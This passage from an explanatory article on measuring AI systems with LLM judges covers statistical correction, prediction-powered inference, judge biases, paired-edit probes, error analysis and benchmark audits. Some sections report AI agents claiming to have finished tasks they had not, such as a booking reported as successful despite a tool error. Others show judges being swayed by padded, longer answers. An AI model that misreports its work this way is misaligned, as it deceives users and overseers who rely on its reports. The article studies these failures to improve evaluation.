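where TPR and TNR are the true-pass and true-fail rates, n is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. With a small adjustment for modest samples, the invented company's interval comes out at 63.9% to 76.0%. More judge marks would barely narrow it, because n affects only the first term, which is already small. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 120 bad answers, so further labels on bad answers would help most. The team can't get them by simply labelling more of what the judge rejected, though. That would leave out the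 bad answers the judge let through and make the true-fail rate look better than it is.

The denominator, the true-pass rate plus the true-fail rate minus one, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, and 0.55 for the company's judge. A one-point error in the judged rate becomes an error of 1/J points in the corrected rate, or 1.8 points here. Fiedler proposes reporting J before anyone relies on a corrected score. He argues that when J is low, the right response is often to be more cautious about every estimate rather than to switch formulas.

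Even with a good judge, small changes in the measured error rates can greatly change the corrected figure when the team is estimating something rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs from different reviewers as similar or not similar, and took its error rates from 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%), so its J was about 0.84. If such a classifier called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. If it had classified two more of the 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, the corrected figure would be 4.6%. The study handled this uncertainty well by redrawing both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times and taking its intervals from the spread of the results. It also stated that the method assumes constant error rates across all the pairs.

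According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts. The paper's method estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together.

### Prediction-powered inference

The company's corrected interval is wider than the one it would get from its 400 labels alone, which give an estimate of 70% with an interval of 65.5% to 74.5%. The correction formula uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates but leaves out the most direct evidence in them, that 70% of the labelled answers were good.

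*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the labels when they are a random sample of the conversations that the company cares about. For an average, the formula is

**estimate = average judge score on the unlabelled items + average of (goal label − judge score) on the labelled items**

with 1 for a good answer or a pass and 0 for a bad answer or a fail. The second term is the judge's average error, with its sign turned round so that adding it removes the bias. In the invented test set, the judge wrongly failed 14 answers and wrongly passed 48, so this term is (14 − 48) / 400 = −8.5 points. The estimate is 78.5% − 8.5 = 70%, as before, but the interval is now 66.1% to 73.9%.

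The method works because the team no longer has to estimate the success rate from the labels alone. It only has to estimate the average difference between the label and the judge's mark, and this varies less from answer to answer if the judge is reasonably good. With a poor judge the difference can vary more than the labels do, and the estimate becomes worse than using the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight:

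estimate = average goal label + weight × (average judge score on unlabelled items − average judge score on labelled items).

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. For the company's judge, the best weight is about 0.66, which narrows the interval slightly to 66.4%–73.6%.

| Invented company's estimate | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
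| Judge's marks on 10,000 answers, uncorrected | 78.5% | 77.7–79.3% |
| 400 staff labels alone | 70% | 65.5–74.5% |
| Correction formula | 70% | 63.9–76.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 66.1–73.9% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 70% | 66.4–73.6% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the last three rows is not specific to these numbers. It proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples when the labelled answers are a random subset. For pass-or-fail marks, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that the paper's general model allows.

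The older correction formula can still give the right score when the labels come from an earlier version, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the company's 400 labels come from the old version and the new version solves 80% of problems. With the same error rates, the judge passes 84% of the new version's answers, and the correction formula returns 80%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 8.5 points and returns 75.5%, which is too low because the judge's average error depends on how many answers are bad. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason. A team with a fresh random sample of labels should use prediction-powered inference. A team that has to reuse old labels can try the correction formula, but the result is reliable only if the error rates have stayed the same.

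Neither method can correct flawed human labels. Guerdan and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that prediction-powered inference treats a single human rating per item as the truth. If the rating form made staff choose one answer where two were reasonable, the method will shift the judge's score towards those forced choices.

### How accurate recent judges are

The invented judge's J of 0.55 is not unusually low. Fiedler had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge whether two smaller models had correctly answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. He measured J separately for each judge, subject and answering model.

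| Judge | Maths, Gemma 3 12B | Maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | Biology, Gemma 3 12B | Biology, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The interval around the J of 0.09 includes zero, so Mistral Large may have been no better than chance on those biology answers. At that value, the correction would multiply an error in the judged rate by about 11. Two judges and two subjects are too few for a general estimate of how good judges are, but a team that used a judge's J for maths to correct its biology scores would have been badly wrong.

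Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1, against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They asked whether a team with a fixed number of human labels should use them to correct a judge, or ignore the judge and average the labels. For a judge whose true-pass and true-fail rates are equal, the correction formula can do better than averaging the labels only if both rates exceed about 85%, even when the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges was accurate enough on the Arena data, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker ones. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The task seems to matter as much as the judge, and some of the apparent error on the Arena data may be ordinary disagreement between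 users about which answer they like. The result applies only to the correction formula, and PPI++ would be harder for the labels alone to beat.

In the same study, correction improved some rankings and worsened others. The researchers ranked six older models by win rate, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. The table shows the share of splits in which the ranking matched the human one exactly.

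| Judge | Votes used for error rates | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so correcting its scores with few labels removed little bias and added a lot of noise. With more labels, the correction helped. If the hypothetical company only wants to know which version is better, it should therefore also look at the uncorrected comparison. If the corrected and uncorrected comparisons disagree, the company probably has too few labels to tell which version is better.

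### How many labels a judge can save

Companies use judges to avoid paying for labels, so it matters how many labels a judge can replace. Dorner and colleagues worked this out for pass-or-fail marks. They considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a random sample of labels plus any number of judge marks, and proved that none has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The most it can do is make the labels worth

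1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the goal labels. For the company's judge ρ² is about 0.38, so the factor is 1.6. With unlimited judge marks, its 400 labels would be as informative as about 640 labels without a judge. This is a useful saving, but the company still needs hundreds of labels.

Their main result concerns systems that are better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the goal labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true success rate, ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the factor cannot exceed 2. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels a team needs, however many answers it marks.

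For example, the invented judge's agreement of 84.5% is above the assistant's 70% success rate, so the two-fold limit does not yet apply to it. If the assistant improves until it solves 95% of problems while the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge correctly fails 3% of all answers (60% of the bad 5%) and wrongly fails 4.75% (5% of the good 95%). Most of its "fail" marks are then on good answers. Its agreement rises to about 93%, but this is below the assistant's new success rate. The judge also helps less than before to measure the assistant, because a set of labels used with the judge is worth only 1.25 times as many labels without it.

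A judge can have high agreement with the correct marks without reducing the number of labels a team needs. If an assistant solves 90% of problems and a judge passes 90% of answers at random, the judge's marks will be correct 82% of the time, and its pass rate will on average equal the assistant's true success rate. But the marks contain no information about which answers are good, so the team would need just as many labels as it would without the judge.

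Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the best possible factor was often well below 2. It exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Although these models are old, the proof also applies to today's strongest judge when it evaluates a system that does the task better.

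The main way around the limit is to find a task where judging is much easier than doing. A judge that can look up whether a refund arrived has an easier job than the assistant that had to arrange it, and may make far fewer mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises in proportion as the judge makes fewer mistakes relative to the system it judges, so a judge that makes half as many can reach a factor of 4. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a pass or fail also helped in their tests, though the factor stayed below 2 when the system was stronger than the judge. They suggest that dividing the items into groups and sampling from each might raise the factor somewhat, but in their tests on the strongest models, adding a judge to this kind of sampling still rarely gained more than a factor of 2.

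## Finding the cases where proxy and goal disagree

The invented support company knows that its judge passes 40% of bad answers, but that figure doesn't show which ones. If the judge missed them at random, the team could correct the total and keep using the judge. If the missed answers have something in common, the team may be able to fix the judge, or at least stop using it on that kind of answer.

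### Reading all four cells

The 400 test answers fall into four groups: those that the judge and the staff both pass, those that both fail, the false passes and the false fails. Even a team short of time has to read more than the 62 disagreements, because a feature common among the judge's errors may be just as common among the answers it graded correctly. For example, 38 of the 48 false passes are long answers, say over 150 words, but the assistant might write long answers to everything. Length is informative here because only 22 of the 72 bad answers that the judge caught are long. Similarly, a feature of the false fails is informative only if it is rarer among the good answers that the judge passed.

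In some of the agreements, the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it may fail an answer for its curt tone and miss the wrong price in it. It will then probably pass a friendlier answer with the same wrong price. Reading a couple of dozen agreements alongside the judge's stated reasons will catch some of these cases. The reasons are only a hint, because a language model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict.

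### Choosing which answers to label

A random sample is the simplest basis for estimating a rate, because every conversation has the same chance of selection. But it is an inefficient way to collect divergence cases. The company labelled 400 answers to find 62 of them, and a sample of that size has about a two-in-three chance of missing a failure that affects one conversation in a thousand.

The team therefore adds answers it expects to be informative. It can run a second judge, built on a different model, over the 10,000 unlabelled conversations and pick out those where the two judges disagree, since one of them must be wrong about each. If the judge gives a numerical score, the highest-scoring answers are also worth checking, because selection or training would favour them. The team also labels extra conversations where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those involving large refunds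 or closed accounts, even if the judge is usually right about them.

These extra labels do not give a rate until the team weights them. Suppose the two judges conflict on 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and the staff label 100 random conversations from that group and 100 from the rest. The invented results for the company's own judge are:

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | False passes found | Conversations per label | Estimated false passes |
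|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges conflict | 1,000 | 100 | 39 | 10 | 390 |
| Judges agree | 9,000 | 100 | 9 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 48 | | 1,200 |

If the team counted all 200 labels equally, it would conclude that 24% of the judge's verdicts are false passes. The weighted estimate is 1,200 out of 10,000, or 12%, which matches the 48 in 400 from the random sample.

Targeting found as many false passes with 200 labels as random sampling found with 400, but it did not make the estimated rate more precise. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 2.6 points, while a plain random sample of 200 would have given 2.3. This is because the estimate depends mostly on the larger group, which supplied only 100 of the labels.

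Weighting also requires that every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the team had labelled only the conflicts, it would have missed the estimated 810 false passes that both judges share, about two thirds of the total, and no weighting could have recovered them. Conversations that a supervisor happens to remember are worth reading, but they have no known chance of selection, so the team should leave them out when it calculates rates.

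### Slicing the errors

A *slice* is a subset of the outputs that share some feature, such as length, topic or language. Half of the 120 bad answers in the invented test set are long, and the judge does much worse on that slice.

| Bad answers | Judge passes | Judge fails | True-fail rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (60) | 38 | 22 | 37% | 26–49% |
| Short (60) | 10 | 50 | 83% | 72–91% |
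| All (120) | 48 | 72 | 60% | 51–69% |

The overall rate of 60% describes neither group well. The judge might be good enough to use as it is on short answers, but on long ones it passes more bad answers than it rejects.

Patterns like this can easily appear by chance. If a team runs independent tests on 20 features that don't affect the judge, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Small slices make this worse, because two or three answers can produce a striking percentage.

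As standard defences, the team can list its slices before it looks at the errors, search for patterns in half of the labels and test them on the other half, or demand stronger evidence when it runs more tests. With 20 slices, the simplest correction requires a difference of about three standard errors instead of two. The length difference in the invented data is about six. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) ran 43 tests and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results a study reports as real. Two of their results were no longer significant after the correction, and they based no claims on them.

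Even a real difference between slices doesn't show what caused it. The assistant may write its long answers mainly about complicated bills, so a gap between long and short answers may come from the judge being poor at billing rather than from length.

### Paired-edit probes

To separate the effect of length from the effects of features that vary with it, the team can change one thing in an answer and run the judge again. The verdict should stay the same when the edit is irrelevant to the goal, such as a change to the length, the order of the points or the politeness. It should change when the team edits something that matters to the goal, for example by replacing the correct refund deadline with a wrong one, or by changing a tool's reply from "refund issued" to an error message while leaving the assistant's cheerful closing line alone. The team needs both kinds of edit, because a judge that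 passed every answer would also give the same verdict after every harmless edit.

The invented team takes the 50 short bad answers that the judge correctly failed and pads each one to more than 150 words. Staff confirm that the padded answers are still bad. The judge now passes 18 of them. It had already passed the other 10 short bad answers, and assuming padding would not change those verdicts, it would pass 28 of 60, or 47%, up from 17% before padding. It passes 63% of the bad answers that were long to begin with, so length itself seems to explain about two thirds of the gap between short and long bad answers. Something else about the long answers, perhaps their subject, explains the rest.

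In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of probe on seven judges. They credit the idea to earlier work by Ribeiro and others on testing ordinary task models. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, register or word order. Others made the claim overreach, such as by turning "some" into "all" or deleting "may". Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set its cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

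On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the second measure at 56.1%, while Llama 4 Scout scored 9.3%. The judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time but a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time. A team that tested them only on harmless edits would have rated them all excellent and missed these failures.

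These figures are not a forecast for customer support, because most of the judges were small, cheap models and a deleted "may" is subtler than a wrong refund deadline. The paper also needs careful reading, since its abstract reports a result about prompting for accuracy that the body lists as not measured. The main comparison is sounder, because three people checked the edits without knowing which sentence in each pair was the original.

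Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless passed that check. Padding caused the most trouble. The model that wrote the edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something new. In the first batch, most of the annotators thought that 67.4% of 46 padded sentences made a stronger or weaker claim than the original. Three rewrites of the model's instructions did not fix this. A program that rejected edits containing any of a list of such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often, so the researchers dropped all the padding edits. A support team that pads answers with a language model should expect the same problem, which is why the staff in the invented example read all 50.

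### Length, order and self-preference

Researchers also use paired edits to measure the best-known biases of AI judges. Soumik tested judges on answers with added filler and answers with useful content cut off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama were among the judges that favoured the longer text in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised the filler but still preferred the complete answer to the shortened one, as a good judge should. A test with filler alone could not have distinguished a judge that recognises filler from one that just prefers short answers.

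The largest recent study reached a different conclusion about length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured length bias on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human votes. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. They suggest that teams using standard pairwise instructions no longer need to make length bias their top priority, but warn that it may persist under other instructions or on other tasks.

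That near-zero correlation is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In Soumik's test, the same Llama model strongly preferred the longer of two equivalent answers. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, including length, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that agrees with most of those votes would probably show some correlation with length even if it had no bias. The small correlations may therefore partly reflect how the study calculated them. In any case, they come from comparisons between two answers, whereas the invented judge marks one answer at a time, so the company should rely on its own probe.

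Order bias can affect a judge only when it compares answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Yet the last two were among the most repeatable judges in the study, with test-retest reliability above 0.98.

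Order matters more when the comparison is difficult. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 7.7% of the MT-Bench pairs but on 25.3% of the pairs in JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers and are harder to judge. Swapping the order takes little effort, and if the verdict changes, the team can count the pair as a tie.

*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family, is harder to establish. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that work with images as well as text tended to score their own outputs higher, and were more sensitive to length than to order. Soumik found no uniform link between a judge's preferences and its own family in 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers. A higher score for a judge's own output is weak evidence of bias, because the output may be better. Goal labels let a team control for quality.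 If the company's judge and its new assistant use the same underlying model, the team can take only the answers that staff labelled bad and check whether the judge passes a higher share of those written by that model than of the rest.

### Credit for unfinished work

An AI agent can report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, and a judge may accept the report. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues measured how often this happens and tried to reduce it. They used one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the judge. In τ-bench, the agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so the goal label did not depend on the agent's claims. In WebShop, the agent had to buy a product that matched a request.

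The judge read the agent's messages, its actions and the tools' outputs, but could not see the final database. It used either a generic rubric or one that the researchers developed using labelled examples. For the second, they had a model read cases that the judge had marked wrongly, together with the true outcomes, and rewrite the rubric. They kept the version that agreed best with separate validation labels, then tested it on new tasks.

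| Judge's instructions | τ-bench: false passes among 52 failures | τ-bench: false fails among 10 successes | WebShop: false passes among 47 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 (17%) | 8 | 23 (49%) |
| Developed rubric | 6 (12%) | 8 | 22 (47%) |
| Generic rubric plus four labelled examples | 17 (33%) | 7 | – |

The drop from 9 to 6 is a third, not roughly half as Quinn and colleagues describe it, and amounts to three conversations. They acknowledge that the difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant. With both rubrics, the judge also rejected eight of the ten successful τ-bench conversations, and its Youden's J was below 0.1, barely better than chance. A judge that rejects so much good work is not much use, even if false passes matter most. The researchers argue that they do, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use while a false fail only requires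 a retry.

They also divide the τ-bench failures into groups and conclude that the developed rubric helps most when an agent writes fluently about a hard task. In the group with the biggest difference, the judge wrongly passed one of eight conversations under the developed rubric and three under the other. The idea is plausible, but a difference of two conversations is not enough to support it.

The individual cases are more useful than the rates. In one, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some flights but never made the change. In another, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the judge passed it under the generic rubric. More records might not have prevented the judge's mistake, since the error message was already in the transcript. The invented team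 can copy this case as a probe that pairs a tool error with a confident closing message.

### Audits that miss the weak spot

An audit can include thousands of checks and still provide little evidence about the judgment most likely to go wrong. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle several tasks in one conversation, reports 94.0% agreement between 2,880 decisions by AI judges and one author's review.

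| Decision | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a task's status changed | 1,850 | 94.2% |
| Whether one task depends on another | 650 | 96.8% |
| Whether an unprompted suggestion fits the context | 190 | 95.3% |
| Whether an unprompted suggestion helps the user | 190 | 81.6% |

Only the last row concerns benefit to the user, and it makes up less than 7% of the decisions. If agreement on that row had been 50%, overall agreement would still have been about 92%. Overall agreement is therefore almost no help in judging whether an assistant's suggestions are useful.

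The reviewer also saw each of the judge's verdicts and marked whether it was acceptable, instead of labelling the case independently. This probably raises agreement, because a person may accept a verdict that they would not have reached alone. With only one reviewer, there is also no way to tell how much another person would have differed. Zhang and colleagues call the audit a preliminary check and do not base their main ranking on the measure of helpful suggestions.

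A different problem arises when a team checks one proxy against another that reads the same text. Weon and Kang give an example from September 2026. To find prompts that one model refused and another answered, they scored how different the two models' replies were, using only the first 50 characters of each. The score agreed almost perfectly with a keyword rule that read the same 50 characters (AUC 0.985). (*AUC* is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the score was compared with decisions based on the complete replies, the AUC was 0.592.

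The models' stock openings explain much of the difference. When asked how to steal a car, one model began by announcing its thinking process, and the other began with "I cannot provide". The score and the keyword rule both counted this as a disagreement, although both models went on to refuse. Eleven of the 13 pairs that the keyword rule flagged were of this kind. The full-reply decisions are also doubtful, because they came from an AI judge that found disagreement on 15.6% of prompts, while human reviewers found it on 2.8%.

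Weon and Kang ran a cleaner test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. They kept the scoring method, the keyword-style rule and the judgments of correctness the same, and changed only how many characters of the reply the score and the rule both used. At 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the rule than against correctness. The validation looked most convincing at this length, even though the score gave no information about correctness. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. Weon and Kang examined 20 cases in all and could not reach a verdict on 13 of them, and none was a system in commercial use, so their work shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

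The invented company would make this mistake if it checked its judge by searching the same conversations for phrases like "your refund is on its way" instead of looking at the payment records, because the judge and the search would both rely on the assistant's promise.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of a proxy and goal disagreeing unnoticed predates AI judges. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The goal was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. That sounds like a reasonable proxy because sick people generally cost more to treat.

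The researchers had the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. They compared the number of active chronic illnesses in patients with the same risk score. At the score where the programme enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 of these illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against its own target would have found little wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

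This kind of slice takes cases with the same score and compares them on the goal, whereas the invented team took cases with the same goal label and compared the verdicts. It suits a numerical score with a cut-off because it shows which patients have to be sicker than others to get the same score.

The researchers then contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, and it reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They measured this on existing data, and the paper does not report whether patients' care improved. New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop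 using it.

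## Logging failures, and what audits of coding tests found

The invented support company has 62 divergence cases from its test set and more from its targeted samples and edited answers. An engineer could read them all in a couple of days, but nobody else could use the impressions they formed. *Error analysis* turns this reading into a list of failure types with a count for each, so the team can decide what to repair first.

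### From notes to counts

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes the routine for developers who want to know how their AI product fails. It also works on an evaluator's mistakes, but for each false pass developers then have to explain both what the assistant did wrong and why the judge missed it.

The reader starts with the full record of a run, called a *transcript* or *trace*, which includes the assistant's tool calls and their results, because the final reply is often not enough. In an example from *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a customer asks about order ABC123, and the assistant replies that it can't find the order and asks the customer to check the number, which seems reasonable by itself. The transcript shows that the assistant had already looked up the correct format for order numbers and a tip that new users should check their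 confirmation email, but it mentioned neither.

For each transcript, the reader writes a short free-text note about the first thing that went wrong, because later errors often follow from it. If the assistant opens the wrong customer's account, every figure it quotes afterwards will be wrong, and noting each one separately would make one mistake look like several. The reader describes what happened and leaves the cause for later. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025) also advises against starting with a ready-made list of failure types, since the types should come from the notes.

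The reader then groups similar notes and counts them. The invented company's 62 cases fall into six types.

| What the assistant did | Judge's error | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Promised an action that never took place | False pass | 19 |
| Quoted an old price or deadline | False pass | 12 |
| Answered a related question instead of the customer's | False pass | 10 |
| Gave the fix for a different product | False pass | 7 |
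| Correctly refused a request | False fail | 9 |
| Gave a correct answer in a sentence or two | False fail | 5 |

If the team had taken its failure types from the rubric, it would have grouped old prices and wrong products together as factual errors. The two need different fixes, because the judge needs a current price list to catch old prices and a record of what the customer bought to catch wrong products.

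The team can also use the counts to estimate how much a repair could help. If a check against the payment records caught all 19 broken promises, the judge would fail 91 of the 120 bad answers instead of 72, and its true-fail rate would rise from 60% to 76%. The team would need newly labelled conversations to confirm this.

Staff reading disputed cases may find that the label was wrong and the judge was right. If they correct only those labels, the judge's agreement with the labels can only go up, because nobody has checked the cases where the judge and the staff agreed. They should also recheck a random sample of the agreed cases.

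Husain and Shankar advise reading transcripts until new ones stop adding or changing failure types, a point that qualitative researchers call *theoretical saturation*. In their later guide, *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they recommend reading at least 100. This rule of thumb works for common failures, but a sample of that size can easily miss rare ones. Saturation also comes sooner if the types are vague, since almost any failure fits under "unhelpful answer".

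The last step is to return to the evaluator. Husain and Shankar recommend using a program for any failure that an objective rule can identify and a judge for the rest, with 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure the judge handles. The company can write a program that checks the payment records for promised refunds, but it needs a judge to recognise an answer to the wrong question. Because each judge requires so many labelled examples, the team will not want a separate one for every row of its table.

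### What goes into a failure log

The table of types is a summary. The failure log keeps the cases behind it, so that someone who joins the team a year later can see what "promised an action that never took place" meant and whether anyone fixed it. One entry in the invented company's log looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | A customer reports that the company charged her twice for a headset |
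| Output | A 190-word reply that explains the double charge and promises a refund within five days |
| Proxy score | Solved |
| Goal label | Not solved: the payment records contain no refund |
| Type | Promised an action that never took place |
| Suspected cause | The judge reads only the conversation; the length of the reply may also have helped it pass |
| Severity | High: the customer is out of pocket and thinks the matter is closed |
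| Evaluator version | Judge prompt 7, rubric edition 3, with the name and date of the underlying model |
| Action | Give the judge the result of a payment lookup, then retest it on this case and on one where the refund exists; report the false promise to the assistant's developers |
| Owner | Lead engineer for the judge; retest due in two weeks |

The type and the suspected cause have separate fields because staff observed the type, while the cause is a guess until someone tests it. The company's padded answers showed that length sways the judge, but that doesn't prove length mattered in this conversation. The version field matters because a change to the prompt or the underlying model can make an old entry obsolete or bring back an error the team had fixed. The entry names an owner because teams can collect results without acting on them.

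The team should consider severity as well as counts, because twelve errors involving old prices may do less harm than one wrongly closed account. Once the team has fixed a case, it can keep the case as a test to rerun whenever the judge changes. The team shouldn't estimate error rates from the log, though, because many entries come from places where it expected trouble.

### Models that read transcripts

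Reading transcripts by hand becomes impractical when agents produce thousands of long ones. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 71 hacking exercises to agents built on nine models, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%, and several often gave up on hard tasks. Pass rates alone would have hidden much of this. They count a refusal as a failed attempt, but a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

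Automated reading can also uncover faults in the test itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) searched agents' logs with Docent, a tool in which language models look for behaviour that the user describes. The search found that an agent supplied with the official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. The agent's runs were already finished, and the paper had to drop it from the analysis.

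Narrow questions seem to suit this kind of reading best. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites PaperBench, where a judge looks for forbidden web addresses in an agent's log and marks the run for review. Asking a model to invent the failure types is riskier. In *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, Bakshi (2025) describes a lesson where ChatGPT grouped a set of notes but left out a type for runs where the assistant had failed to call a tool, a gap found by sorting the notes by hand. Husain and Shankar therefore tell developers to annotate the first 30 transcripts themselves, before a model's guesses can influence them. With the tool in *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026), a person likewise writes the notes first, and the model then updates the list of types and searches earlier transcripts for each new one.

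A model that reads transcripts is also an evaluator, so the team has to check it against people too. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* researchers examined a sample of flagged logs by hand to see how many of the flags were right. This measures the tool's *precision*, but finding out how many problems it missed would require a sample of unflagged logs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and a human rater, but its researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which probably inflated the figures.

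Planting known faults in transcripts and counting how many an evaluator flags can overstate its ability to detect faults, because the count ignores false alarms. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, some of which left the assistant's final reply unchanged. A fairly small judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs with unchanged replies, depending on the type of fault. It can't have detected the faults, because it saw the same text as for the fault-free runs and flagged just as many of those.

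Mohammadi's remedy is to subtract the judge's flag rate on clean runs from its flag rate on faulty versions of the same runs. This is Youden's J measured on matched pairs, and here it comes to zero. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the difference was 0.69 when the judge could see every step but had to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when it was instructed to check each step. Faults in a scripted support desk are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so a perfect score is unlikely to carry over to real transcripts. Still, the result suggests that giving a judge more records isn't enough if its instructions direct it to the final reply.

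### Tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks are the best-documented case of people reading an evaluator's failures one at a time. In SWE-bench, a model receives an issue from an open-source project and the code from before the fix, then writes a change without seeing the tests. The change passes if the tests for the issue now succeed and the other tests still do. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three engineers on each, and filtered out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

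By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

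In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and covered work that the description left out. One of these came from a change to the maths library SymPy that fixed three issues. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three. The other seven problems had various flaws.

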